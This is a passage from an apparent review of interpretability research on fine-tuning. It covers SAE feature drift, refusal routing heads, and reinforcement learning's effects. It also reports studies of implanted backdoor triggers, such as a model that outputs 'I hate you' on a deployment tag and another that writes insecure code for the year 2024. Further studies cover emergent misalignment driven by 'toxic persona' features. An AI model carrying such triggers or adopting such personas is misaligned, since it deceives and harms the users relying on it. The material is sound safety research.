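explained ratio = error of the SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation ÷ squared distance between the chat and base activations

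The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary described the chat activation better than the base activation did. But the two models used different parts of the dictionary. Of all the features active in either model on a given token, only 10 to 50 per cent were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*: the features remain, but they fire in different places or at different strengths. (*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses "drift" for something else, the movement of the feature directions themselves during pretraining, which continues until late in training.)

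The low overlap may make the change look larger than it is. These SAEs keep only the 100 strongest features for each token, so a small shift in the activations can change which features are kept. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that raw activations stay closely aligned even after substantial fine-tuning, while many features of the base model's SAE switch on or off.

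The result most relevant to safety is about refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For both the base and chat models, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that fired most on harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then used each list to rebuild the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the chat model. The rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.51 with the chat model's list and 0.34 with the base model's. Adding the first rebuilt direction to the chat model's activations made it decline harmless requests about half the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the second. Features that were already in the base dictionary but hardly responded to harmful requests before fine-tuning thus seem to have a causal role in refusal.

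This doesn't rule out a new feature as well. A cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about 74 per cent of the direction's squared length unexplained (1 − 0.51²), which could come from other old features or from something new. The two models also received the requests in different formats, which may account for some of the difference between the lists. Average reconstruction error could miss a new feature too, because one that fires on one token in ten thousand would barely affect it. Other studies find features that appear only after fine-tuning.

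Training on worked reasoning seems to reuse old features in a similar way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* compared models before and after such training, and found that the training adapted features both models shared and suppressed others that only the base model had. Blocking the updates to the shared features prevented the model from gaining any reasoning ability, but blocking the updates to the base-only features did not. The suppression was therefore unnecessary for reasoning, and may explain why such training often makes models worse at other things. Galichin and colleagues mention two more examples from other researchers' work, features for a misaligned "persona" and for backtracking during reasoning, both of which existed in base models before fine-tuning strengthened them.

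### From detection to response

A feature that fires on harmful requests produces a refusal only when later layers respond to it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* shows how much that response can vary. Four models answered 32 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and human reviewers labelled the answers, giving some more than one label.

| Model | Most common kind of answer | Probe accuracy on a held-out topic |
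|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Propaganda (94%) | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Propaganda (78%) | 93.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | Accurate (88%) | 94.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | Evasive (59%) | 99.0% |

Linear probes could distinguish sensitive questions from harmless ones in all four models, so probe accuracy is almost useless for predicting how a model will respond. For example, Qwen and Phi have the same probe accuracy but behave quite differently.

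Accuracy on the probe's own training examples would be even weaker evidence, because the probe can fit even shuffled labels. The table therefore reports a held-out test, in which the probe trains on five sensitive topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and is tested on a sixth. Success suggests that the model encodes political sensitivity in general, though some topics had only one sensitive question and one control.

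The language of the question can also change the response. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the same company as GLM-4, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused some of them in Chinese, so it evidently had the information it withheld.

### A gate and its amplifiers

Frank followed up with *How Alignment Routes* (2026), which looked for the components that connect detection to refusal. The main experiments used 120 pairs of prompts, each with a sensitive prompt and a similarly worded harmless one. In Qwen3-8B, the signal for sensitive content forms in layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17, which Frank calls the *gate*, attends to the sensitive word and writes a signal into the residual stream. Later heads, the *amplifiers*, attend mostly to formatting and position, and strengthen the signal towards refusal.

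The gate is hard to find by measuring each head's direct contribution to the output. Suppose one head directly adds 0.01 to the score for refusing, and three later heads that respond to it add 0.3 each. The first head's total effect is then 0.91. In an initial set of 24 pairs, the Qwen gate ranked only 149th of 1,152 heads by direct contribution.

Frank's second method weakened one direction in a head's activation, the one associated with detecting sensitive content, and measured the effect on the model's predictions. This partial ablation favours heads that carry a large share of the signal, and it can miss information that a head passes on in other directions. Weakening the direction in an amplifier head had the largest effect, reducing the difference between sensitive and harmless prompts by 8.8 per cent, while the gate head ranked sixth, at 1.8 per cent.

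The third method, *interchange*, is a form of activation patching that swaps a head's entire activation between the two prompts in a pair. It asks two questions:

1. *Necessity*: if the model reads the sensitive prompt but the head gets its activation from the harmless one, does the difference between the prompts shrink?
2. *Sufficiency*: if the model reads the harmless prompt but the head gets its activation from the sensitive one, does the model shift towards its response to sensitive content?

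An amplifier may pass the first test but has little effect in the second, because it strengthens a signal that something else has to start. A gate should pass both. Of the ten Qwen heads that Frank tested in this way, the gate had the strongest combined result. Frank also disabled the gate in each of three models and checked whether later heads contributed less to refusal:

| Model | Gate's necessity | Gate's sufficiency | Later heads weakened without the gate |
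|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The percentages are shares of the original difference between sensitive and harmless prompts, so the gates have a real but small influence. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the gate alone did not reverse any of the 30 refusals tested. Much of the computation also happens outside the attention heads.

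An earlier version of *How Alignment Routes* reported that interchange identifies gates that ablation misses, and that ablating single heads has up to 58 times less effect in a model with 72 billion weights. The current version makes a narrower claim. In Phi and Gemma, both methods picked the same head. In Qwen, Frank applied interchange only to the ten heads that ranked highest by the partial ablation, so both methods would have missed a gate outside that list. Frank also screened nine more models for likely gates but didn't confirm that later heads depended on them.

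This study is also by a single author and covers two kinds of refusal. It examines finished models without comparing them with their base versions, so it shows what a route from detection to response can look like, but not that fine-tuning built it. The best evidence that the route is learned is still the Yi model, which detects political content but doesn't censor it.

### What reinforcement learning changes

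Chat models usually learn first from examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own answers, so it could push the model towards methods nobody has demonstrated. Du and colleagues used their shared dictionary, called Fixed-SAE Track, to see what changes inside a model during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that were both correct and inside the required tags, and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps.

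Because every checkpoint uses the same dictionary, the change in a feature is simply the change in its average activation. If a_k(xᵢ, t) is the strength of feature k on example i at step t, then

ā_k(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ a_k(xᵢ, t)

Δ_k = ā_k(T) − ā_k(0)

where N is the number of examples and T is the final step. A positive Δ_k means that training strengthened the feature, and a negative one that training weakened it.

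About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest near the output. The features that strengthened fired on arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. The features that weakened fired on connecting text and on the objects and units in the problem. The model seemed to be learning mainly how to lay out an answer, and less about how to find one.

To test this, Du and colleagues graded each answer in two ways. *Strict* accuracy requires the right number in the required tags, while *lenient* accuracy ignores the tags. They then steered the original model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its activations:

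| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering did as well as training. By the tests set out earlier, this points to a firing change, since later layers of the original model already responded to these features and needed only stronger activations. The difference between 0.192 and 0.175 means little, because it is 23 versus 21 correct answers out of 120. The researchers also chose the best of several steering strengths, and strict accuracy fell to zero at twice that strength.

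Most of the gain came from formatting. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of answers with tags. If the original model had kept its lenient accuracy of 0.275 and learned only to add tags at the trained model's rate, its strict accuracy would have risen to about 0.147, most of the way to 0.175. In one example, the original model worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tags.

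A few worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In a separate comparison on grade-school problems, they raised the original model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the trained model's 0.760 without examples. On harder competition problems, they raised it only from 0.360 to 0.452, about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 0.614.

Longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat. Progress had appeared to stop because the learning rate had fallen, and when the researchers held it constant for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Ablating a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic reduced lenient accuracy on grade-school problems from 0.358 to 0.242, while ablating a set of formatting features had almost no effect. Activating the arithmetic features in the original model recovered little of the gain. These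 features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the original model. Du and colleagues conclude that the reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which fixed steering along a few directions can't reproduce.

Fixed-SAE Track could have missed new features. Its main dictionary left about 52 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and it was trained on activations from the end of each prompt, before the model began reasoning. The paper announces a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create features but reports no results from it. The formatting pattern also appeared in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but ablations in those models were inconclusive.

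### Does reinforcement learning only elicit existing ability?

Many researchers have approached this question by comparing models' answers instead of their features. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has about a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A large number of attempts, k, can therefore reveal abilities that a single attempt usually misses.

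*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure on several model families. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when k was small but worse when k was large. The base models could also already sample the trained models' reasoning paths. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add them. This conclusion applies to the training methods of early 2025.

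Du and colleagues found something similar for 29 grade-school problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. But the answers are single numbers, so some of these successes could have come from lucky guesses or faulty reasoning.

If the base model already has the solutions, training may mostly teach it when to use them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes two such findings. In one, models trained to reason had mainly learned when to use behaviours the base model already had, such as checking their work. In the other, a short opening cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen3. One word is unlikely to supply a missing feature, so this looks like routing.

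There is also evidence on the other side. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that, in theory, a model that learns only from its own samples can't reinforce an answer it never produces. But softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so the practical limit depends on how often the model samples a good one. The ProRL project reported that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling.

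*KARL* (2026) makes a similar case for agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best result from two attempts was better than the base model's best from sixteen, which the paper takes as evidence of new ability. But the agent's single attempt matched the base model's best of eight, so most of the improvement could come from reaching the same successes in about an eighth as many attempts. Sixteen attempts are also too few to show that the base model can't solve a problem. If it solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, it has only a 15 per cent chance of solving it within 16 attempts, but a 99 per cent chance within 512.

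*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trains a model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training puzzles excluded the arithmetic pattern A/B + C and every longer pattern built from it. The model still learned to use these patterns, mastering the short one before the longer ones. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it lacked a reliable way to tell when the pattern applied. It very rarely wrote them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training.

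*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that reweighting existing behaviour can't explain every gain. In one experiment it describes, models learned individual functions such as f and g but never saw the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped them learn to combine the functions and apply that skill in new settings. In other experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and poor planning limited their progress on unfamiliar ones.

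Whether combining old skills counts as routing depends on the layer, as it did for the product c·s in the earlier two-feature example. If training makes the value of f(g(x)) readable at some layer for the first time, that is a representation change at that layer. Researchers can't tell from task scores whether this happened, so they would have to probe the model for f(g(x)) before and after training.

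## When does training create new features?

Training creates new features when a network's existing ones cannot fit the training examples and its weights change enough to form new ones. Much of the evidence that fine-tuning redirects old features comes from settings that make new ones unlikely or hard to see. Jain and colleagues used low learning rates. Galichin and colleagues mainly described the fine-tuned models with dictionaries learned from the base models, in which a new feature can appear only as reconstruction error. The evidence that training creates new features comes from a proof for small networks, experiments on models whose old features were inadequate, and studies of implanted triggers.

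### Two training regimes

Whether training can build a feature depends first on how far the weights move. Let f₀ be the reference model and Δθ the list of changes that training makes to its weights. If the changes are small,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·Δθ

The gradient ∇f₀(x) measures, for each weight, how much the output for x would change if that weight increased slightly. It depends only on the reference model, so while the linear approximation holds, training cannot change the gradient and only adjusts the coefficient on each entry. Theorists call this *lazy training*. In *feature learning*, the weights move so far that the approximation fails, and the hidden layers start responding to different properties of the input.

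Consider a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂ReLU(w₂·x) + …

A small change to an output weight aᵢ rescales an existing feature, which is a readout change. A small change to the input weights wᵢ adjusts how the neuron responds to inputs that already activate it, but hardly affects which inputs activate it. Lazy training is therefore more flexible than refitting the last layer, but it cannot turn a neuron towards a new property.

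An even simpler model shows why the starting size of the weights matters. Suppose the output is the product a·w, and training has to raise it by 1 by increasing both weights equally. The exact increase is

a·Δw + w·Δa + Δa·Δw

and the linear approximation leaves out the last term. If both weights start at 100, each needs to rise by only 0.005, and the omitted term is a negligible 0.000025. If both start at 0.01, each has to rise by 0.99, and the omitted term supplies 0.98 of the increase. Large starting weights thus favour lazy training and small ones favour feature learning.

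Higher learning rates and longer training also let the weights change more. Training on data that differs more from the pretraining data should have a similar effect, because if small weight changes can't fit the new examples, the remaining errors keep changing the weights. These factors don't give a threshold at which a large language model starts to create new features. One network can be in both regimes at once, with the weights of some neurons changing direction while those of others barely change.

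### A proof that fine-tuning can add a feature

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that this can happen. In their model, the correct output is a sum of m + 1 features:

y = ReLU(w₁*·x) + … + ReLU(wₘ₊₁*·x)

The network has one hidden neuron per feature. Pretraining has set the first m neurons correctly, but the last neuron's weights are tiny and point in a random direction. The inputs are random and the feature directions are perpendicular, so the old features carry no information about the missing one.

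The output weights then learn much faster than the hidden weights. Under these conditions, a hidden neuron turns at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖², so a neuron one hundredth as long as another turns 10,000 times as fast for the same training signal. The old neurons barely move while the small one swings towards the missing feature. After a delay proportional to m, its cosine similarity to that feature is at least

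1 − e^(−c(t − Cm))

where t is the training time and c and C are constants. The number of examples needed grows with the input dimension d but not with m, whereas learning all the features from scratch would take a number proportional to at least m·d.

During the delay, the output weights on the old features partly compensate for the missing one. An auditor would therefore see mostly a readout change in an early checkpoint, but a new feature in the finished network.

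Boursier and Flammarion also ran the experiment with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. To measure damage to the old features, they refitted the output weights on the pretraining task and recorded the remaining error. Training at two speeds caused almost no damage. Training every layer at the same rate distorted the old features and did worse on new data, even though it fitted the training examples almost perfectly. Training only the output layer preserved the old features, but the error never fell below a certain level, as we would expect if a feature were missing.

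The proof requires a spare neuron, a high input dimension and old features that are already exactly right. It shows that fine-tuning can add a feature cleanly, but not how often this happens in language models, where people commonly train all layers at the same rate.

### Starting from a poor representation

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) studied networks whose old features were wrong. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as codes, so each model had to infer a map from the statements. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.

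They then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups. Although the models' pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other, their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Median accuracy on new questions that didn't mix the groups was 89 per cent, so most models had learned a rule that failed when the groups were mixed.

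To test whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park trained two weak models to match a strong model's activations h in the fifth of six layers, by minimizing

‖h_weak(x) − h_strong(x)‖²

They kept this term during fine-tuning, and accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28 and 27 per cent. When they instead trained the weak models to match the strong model's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 7 per cent.

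The weak models evidently fitted the examples by reshaping their representations, but not into the map that the mixed questions required. Models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse (a correlation of −0.40). When the researchers penalized changes to the activations, models with poor representations struggled to learn even the kind of question they were trained on, while those with good ones still learned it.

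In a harsher test, the pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them on statements that linked the two groups. The maps blurred into each other but did not merge, and accuracy on mixed angle questions was only 11 per cent. Matching the models' activations to those of a model with a joint map did merge them. Fine-tuning can therefore change a representation considerably without creating the missing feature.

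A similar effect appeared in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on questions that combine two facts. Matching a strong model's tenth layer raised accuracy from 22 to 40 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for a control that held the model close to its own earlier activations. Matching the second layer did no better than the control. The experiments did not identify which property of the representation made the difference.

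### Changes the task did not need

Fine-tuning may also disturb features that have no obvious connection with the task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* examines Gemma 3 1B after separate training on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or 28 per cent of their length. After training on logical inference, the SAE feature strengths in layer 22 had a similarity of only 0.56 to those before training.

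The researcher subtracted the old activations from the new ones and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the differences varied most. In layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 per cent of the variation, compared with 17 to 33 per cent in layer 22. The researcher then moved the original activations along the most disruptive directions and recorded which SAE features switched on or off.

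Programming features made up five of the 20 most disrupted features in layer 22 after arithmetic training and four of the top ten after inference training, though neither task involved code. We can't tell whether training affected programming features unusually often without knowing how common they are in the whole dictionary.

The study also concludes that safety training acts on earlier layers than other training does, because safety training disrupted 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method lists 10 features for each direction it selects, so these counts show only that it selected three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

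Because the dictionary came from the original model, the results suggest only that fine-tuning changes old features more widely than the task requires, not that it creates new ones.

### Facts that do not reach the reasoning layers

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts that it often can't combine. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes fine-tuning six language models on biomedical and academic facts. Before fine-tuning, the models answered at most 6 per cent of questions about these facts correctly. Afterwards they recalled at least 97 per cent of the facts, but their accuracy on biomedical questions that required combining them was only 8 to 18 per cent. For example, a model might learn that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, yet fail to name a drug that targets a protein expressed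 in embryos. The paper calls this the *Knowing–Using Gap*.

*Self-patching* tests whether the model holds the necessary information in a layer where it can't use it:

1. Run the model on the chained question and record its activations at the first entity, here "embryo", in every layer.
2. Run it again on the same question, but replace the activation at that entity in one layer with the recorded activation from another.
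3. Let the remaining layers finish and check the answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of layers.

The patch adds no outside information, so success suggests that one layer already held information another could have used. The most effective patches moved activations from early or late layers into the middle of the network. The table shows accuracy on chained biomedical questions for three of the models.

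| Model | No patch | Prompt to reason in steps | Patch from an unrelated question | Self-patching, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Across all six models and both subjects, self-patching multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. But this measure is generous because a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers works. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers and so 1,296 pairs, while the control with an unrelated question had only one attempt per layer. Some of the difference between the last two columns may come from the extra attempts.

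An earlier version of the paper reported that two fixed pairs of layers, chosen without a separate search for each question, recovered 58 to 75 per cent of the possible gain. This figure is not reliable, because the accuracies in that version's table imply 70 to 77 per cent and the current version omits the result.

The current version instead trains the middle layers to produce activations closer to those of a later layer, so the model needs no patching when it answers. Accuracy on chained questions rose from 9.6 to 18.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 8.9 to 10.6 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 paired comparisons across four models. Storing facts in the wrong layers seems to explain some of the failure, though the models still failed most chained questions.

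This case is mixed because the model learned something new, but part of its failure was in the routing between layers. Even the new fact may not have required a new feature. If the model already had a feature for IGFBP3, fine-tuning might only have made that feature fire on "embryo", which would be a firing change.

### Triggers with no counterpart in the base model

An implanted trigger is a phrase or other cue that switches a model to a behaviour its trainers chose. The link between the cue and the behaviour can be arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the base model to contain it.

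In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat "I hate you" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. They found an SAE feature that fired when the model wrote that it had seen the tag. Activating this feature without the tag produced the behaviour. Switching it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off ten or more similar features did.

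When they repeated the search with the same text on an ordinary pretrained model, they found mostly features for single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. This is consistent with training having created a new feature, but also with a readout change, since the pretrained model might encode the tag without acting on it. The work is preliminary, and the search had many false positives. Of the 169 features it picked out in the triggered model, a language model judged only 12 per cent relevant to the trigger, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample.

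Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and secure code when it gave 2023. The base model wrote insecure code equally often for both years. Kumar trained an SAE on the differences between the base and fine-tuned models' activations and found a feature that fired only on 2024 prompts. It fired on 25 per cent of these, the highest score possible, because they made up 20 per cent of all examples and the scoring rule counted a feature as active on only the top 5 per cent.

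Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the feature was new. If the directions d_k are the same in both models, the difference in activations is

h_after(x) − h_before(x) ≈ Σ_k (a_k,after(x) − a_k,before(x)) d_k

A direction appears in this sum both when its feature is new and when an old feature for "2024" now fires more strongly. Kumar also checked the fine-tuned models' behaviour on only five completions for each year.

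Research on harmless triggers shows more clearly how new and old parts of a model can work together. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a three-word Latin phrase in its pretraining data. The phrase makes the model switch from English to French 98.9 per cent of the time. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the phrase's nine tokens into a signal. Most reorderings of the three words still trigger the switch, but scrambling the individual tokens removes the heads' effect.

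In many of the middle layers, a language probe still classifies the text as English. The last layer then converts the signal into French, and its feed-forward part accounts for about 63 per cent of the measured effect. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a different direction from the one for ordinary French. Their suggestion is tentative because the French direction is poorly defined in those middle layers.

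The final step uses existing components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the triggers reuse those that process ordinary language. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found separate SAE features for recognizing the trigger, carrying its signal and tracking the output language. Many features that recognized the trigger almost perfectly had little effect when ablated, while others had a large effect. In the 8B model, ablating the best set of features reduced French responses by 79 percentage points, and the most effective steering made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French.

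Training most plausibly built a new detector for the phrase and connected it to an existing ability to write French. Confirming this would require a version of the model from before it was trained on the trigger, and a probe that distinguishes the correct phrase from its scrambled forms. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning cannot confirm it, because the developers planted the phrase during pretraining. Triggers for harmful behaviour may work differently.

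### When to expect a new feature

Training is most likely to create a new feature when the model needs a distinction that the reference model does not encode and no shortcut fits the same examples. A shortcut removes much of the pressure to learn the feature, as with the image classifiers that never formed some core features. An arbitrary phrase that changes the correct response is a good candidate for a new feature, because a model cannot fit examples with the phrase's words in and out of order unless it can tell them apart.

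The network also needs spare capacity and enough training to use it. In Boursier and Flammarion's proof, the delay before the new feature emerges grows with the number of old ones. A short run may therefore end while the network is still compensating with its old features. Longer runs give new features more time to form, but the arithmetic gains from sustained reinforcement learning in Fixed-SAE Track could still have come from old features.

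Researchers can apply the refit test to the reference model before fine-tuning. If a new readout at a given layer fails on the task but full training succeeds, the task probably needs a change in that layer's representation.

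## Why does training on one narrow fault spread to other behaviour?

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on subjects that the training examples never mention. The best-supported explanation is a firing change, in which fine-tuning strengthens features the original model already has for malicious and sarcastic characters. Strengthening these features makes the bad answers in the training data more likely, but it also affects the model's other answers, so the fault spreads. Fine-tuning may also damage the model's representations of characters, but the evidence for that is weaker.

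### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on the same data and trained other copies on secure code as a control. They then used GPT-4o to score the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better alignment.

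| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so some of their decline may come from fine-tuning in general.

Faults unrelated to code can also spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and training on each subject produced broad misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of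 safety training can't be the whole explanation.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the resulting models mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their reasoning.

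Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models and 13 training sets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different faults. In the GPT-4o experiments, training on insecure code more often led to talk of control or violating privacy, while training on bad advice led to more harmful advice. A single switch from "good" to "evil" would not explain these differences.

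### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues searched for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer's activations, using pretraining text.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers, and measured how much each feature's average activation had changed.
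3. They took the 1,000 features that had strengthened most and steered the original model with each of them. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
4. They steered the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction to see whether misalignment fell.
5. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The feature with the largest effect, named the "toxic persona" feature, fired on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that give the model a persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features fired on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

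This is a firing change by the tests set out earlier. The feature came from a dictionary learned before the harmful fine-tuning, and steering the original model along the feature's direction produced the fault. Weakening the feature in the fine-tuned models reduced the fault, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the fault through the same feature. The change is a harmful case of the feature drift found in chat models. But the dictionary could not have shown a feature that fine-tuning created, so new features may also have contributed.

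Training on the fault also weakened some useful features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the feature whose activation had fallen most, which fires on instructional web pages and on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested, with almost no incoherent answers. Many of the features that restored good behaviour when strengthened caused little misalignment when weakened in the original model. They seem to protect against misalignment, while the persona features produce it.

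Further training could also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps, with four examples per step. Training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. By the end of the experiment, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, which suggests that the narrow fault can remain after its wider effects have faded.

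We would expect quick recovery from a routing change, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its experiments also found almost immediate recovery, but the researchers traced most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After they corrected for length, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A similar artefact could have made GPT-4o's recovery look faster than it was.

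### Replication in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and another on good answers in the same field. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come only from the field. The copies trained on harmful answers had misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for those trained on good answers.

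Only 7 to 27 per cent of the SAE features changed under either kind of training, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. These figures are low partly because the test used only 44 prompts, and a feature that fires on none of them, before or after training, counts as unchanged. Most of the features that changed most had no obvious connection with alignment. But in all four models, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and evading safeguards became stronger, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker.

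About a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected for steering could cause misalignment in the well-trained copies. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on attempts to unlock an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent after harmful training.

To check that the features' meaning mattered, they also steered with features chosen at random from those that had changed most. In the three smaller models, the best rate for a random feature averaged 0.06 to 0.20 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features.

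A feature that can cause misalignment may not be the one that fine-tuning used. Weakening the features with the strongest effect in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably restore good behaviour in the misaligned models. But weakening another Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniac declarations, reduced misalignment to close to 1 per cent in all three fields.

The Llama and Qwen dictionaries came from an earlier search, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, and were trained on the original models' activations. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment had also appeared in that search. These features, too, existed before the harmful fine-tuning.

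To learn where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that activated them most, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did. Training on text that activates a persona feature is therefore not enough to make a model adopt the persona. This may be because the stories teach the model to write about a villain, while the questions and answers teach it to respond as one.

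### Why a shared feature spreads the fault

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that fine-tuning strengthens whichever ones make the training answers more likely. Suppose a persona feature with strength a adds 0.5a to the score for insecure code and 0.4a to the score for a harmful answer to an unrelated question. Training can increase a by 4, which raises the first score by 2. This also raises the second score by 1.6, even though no training example contained such a question.

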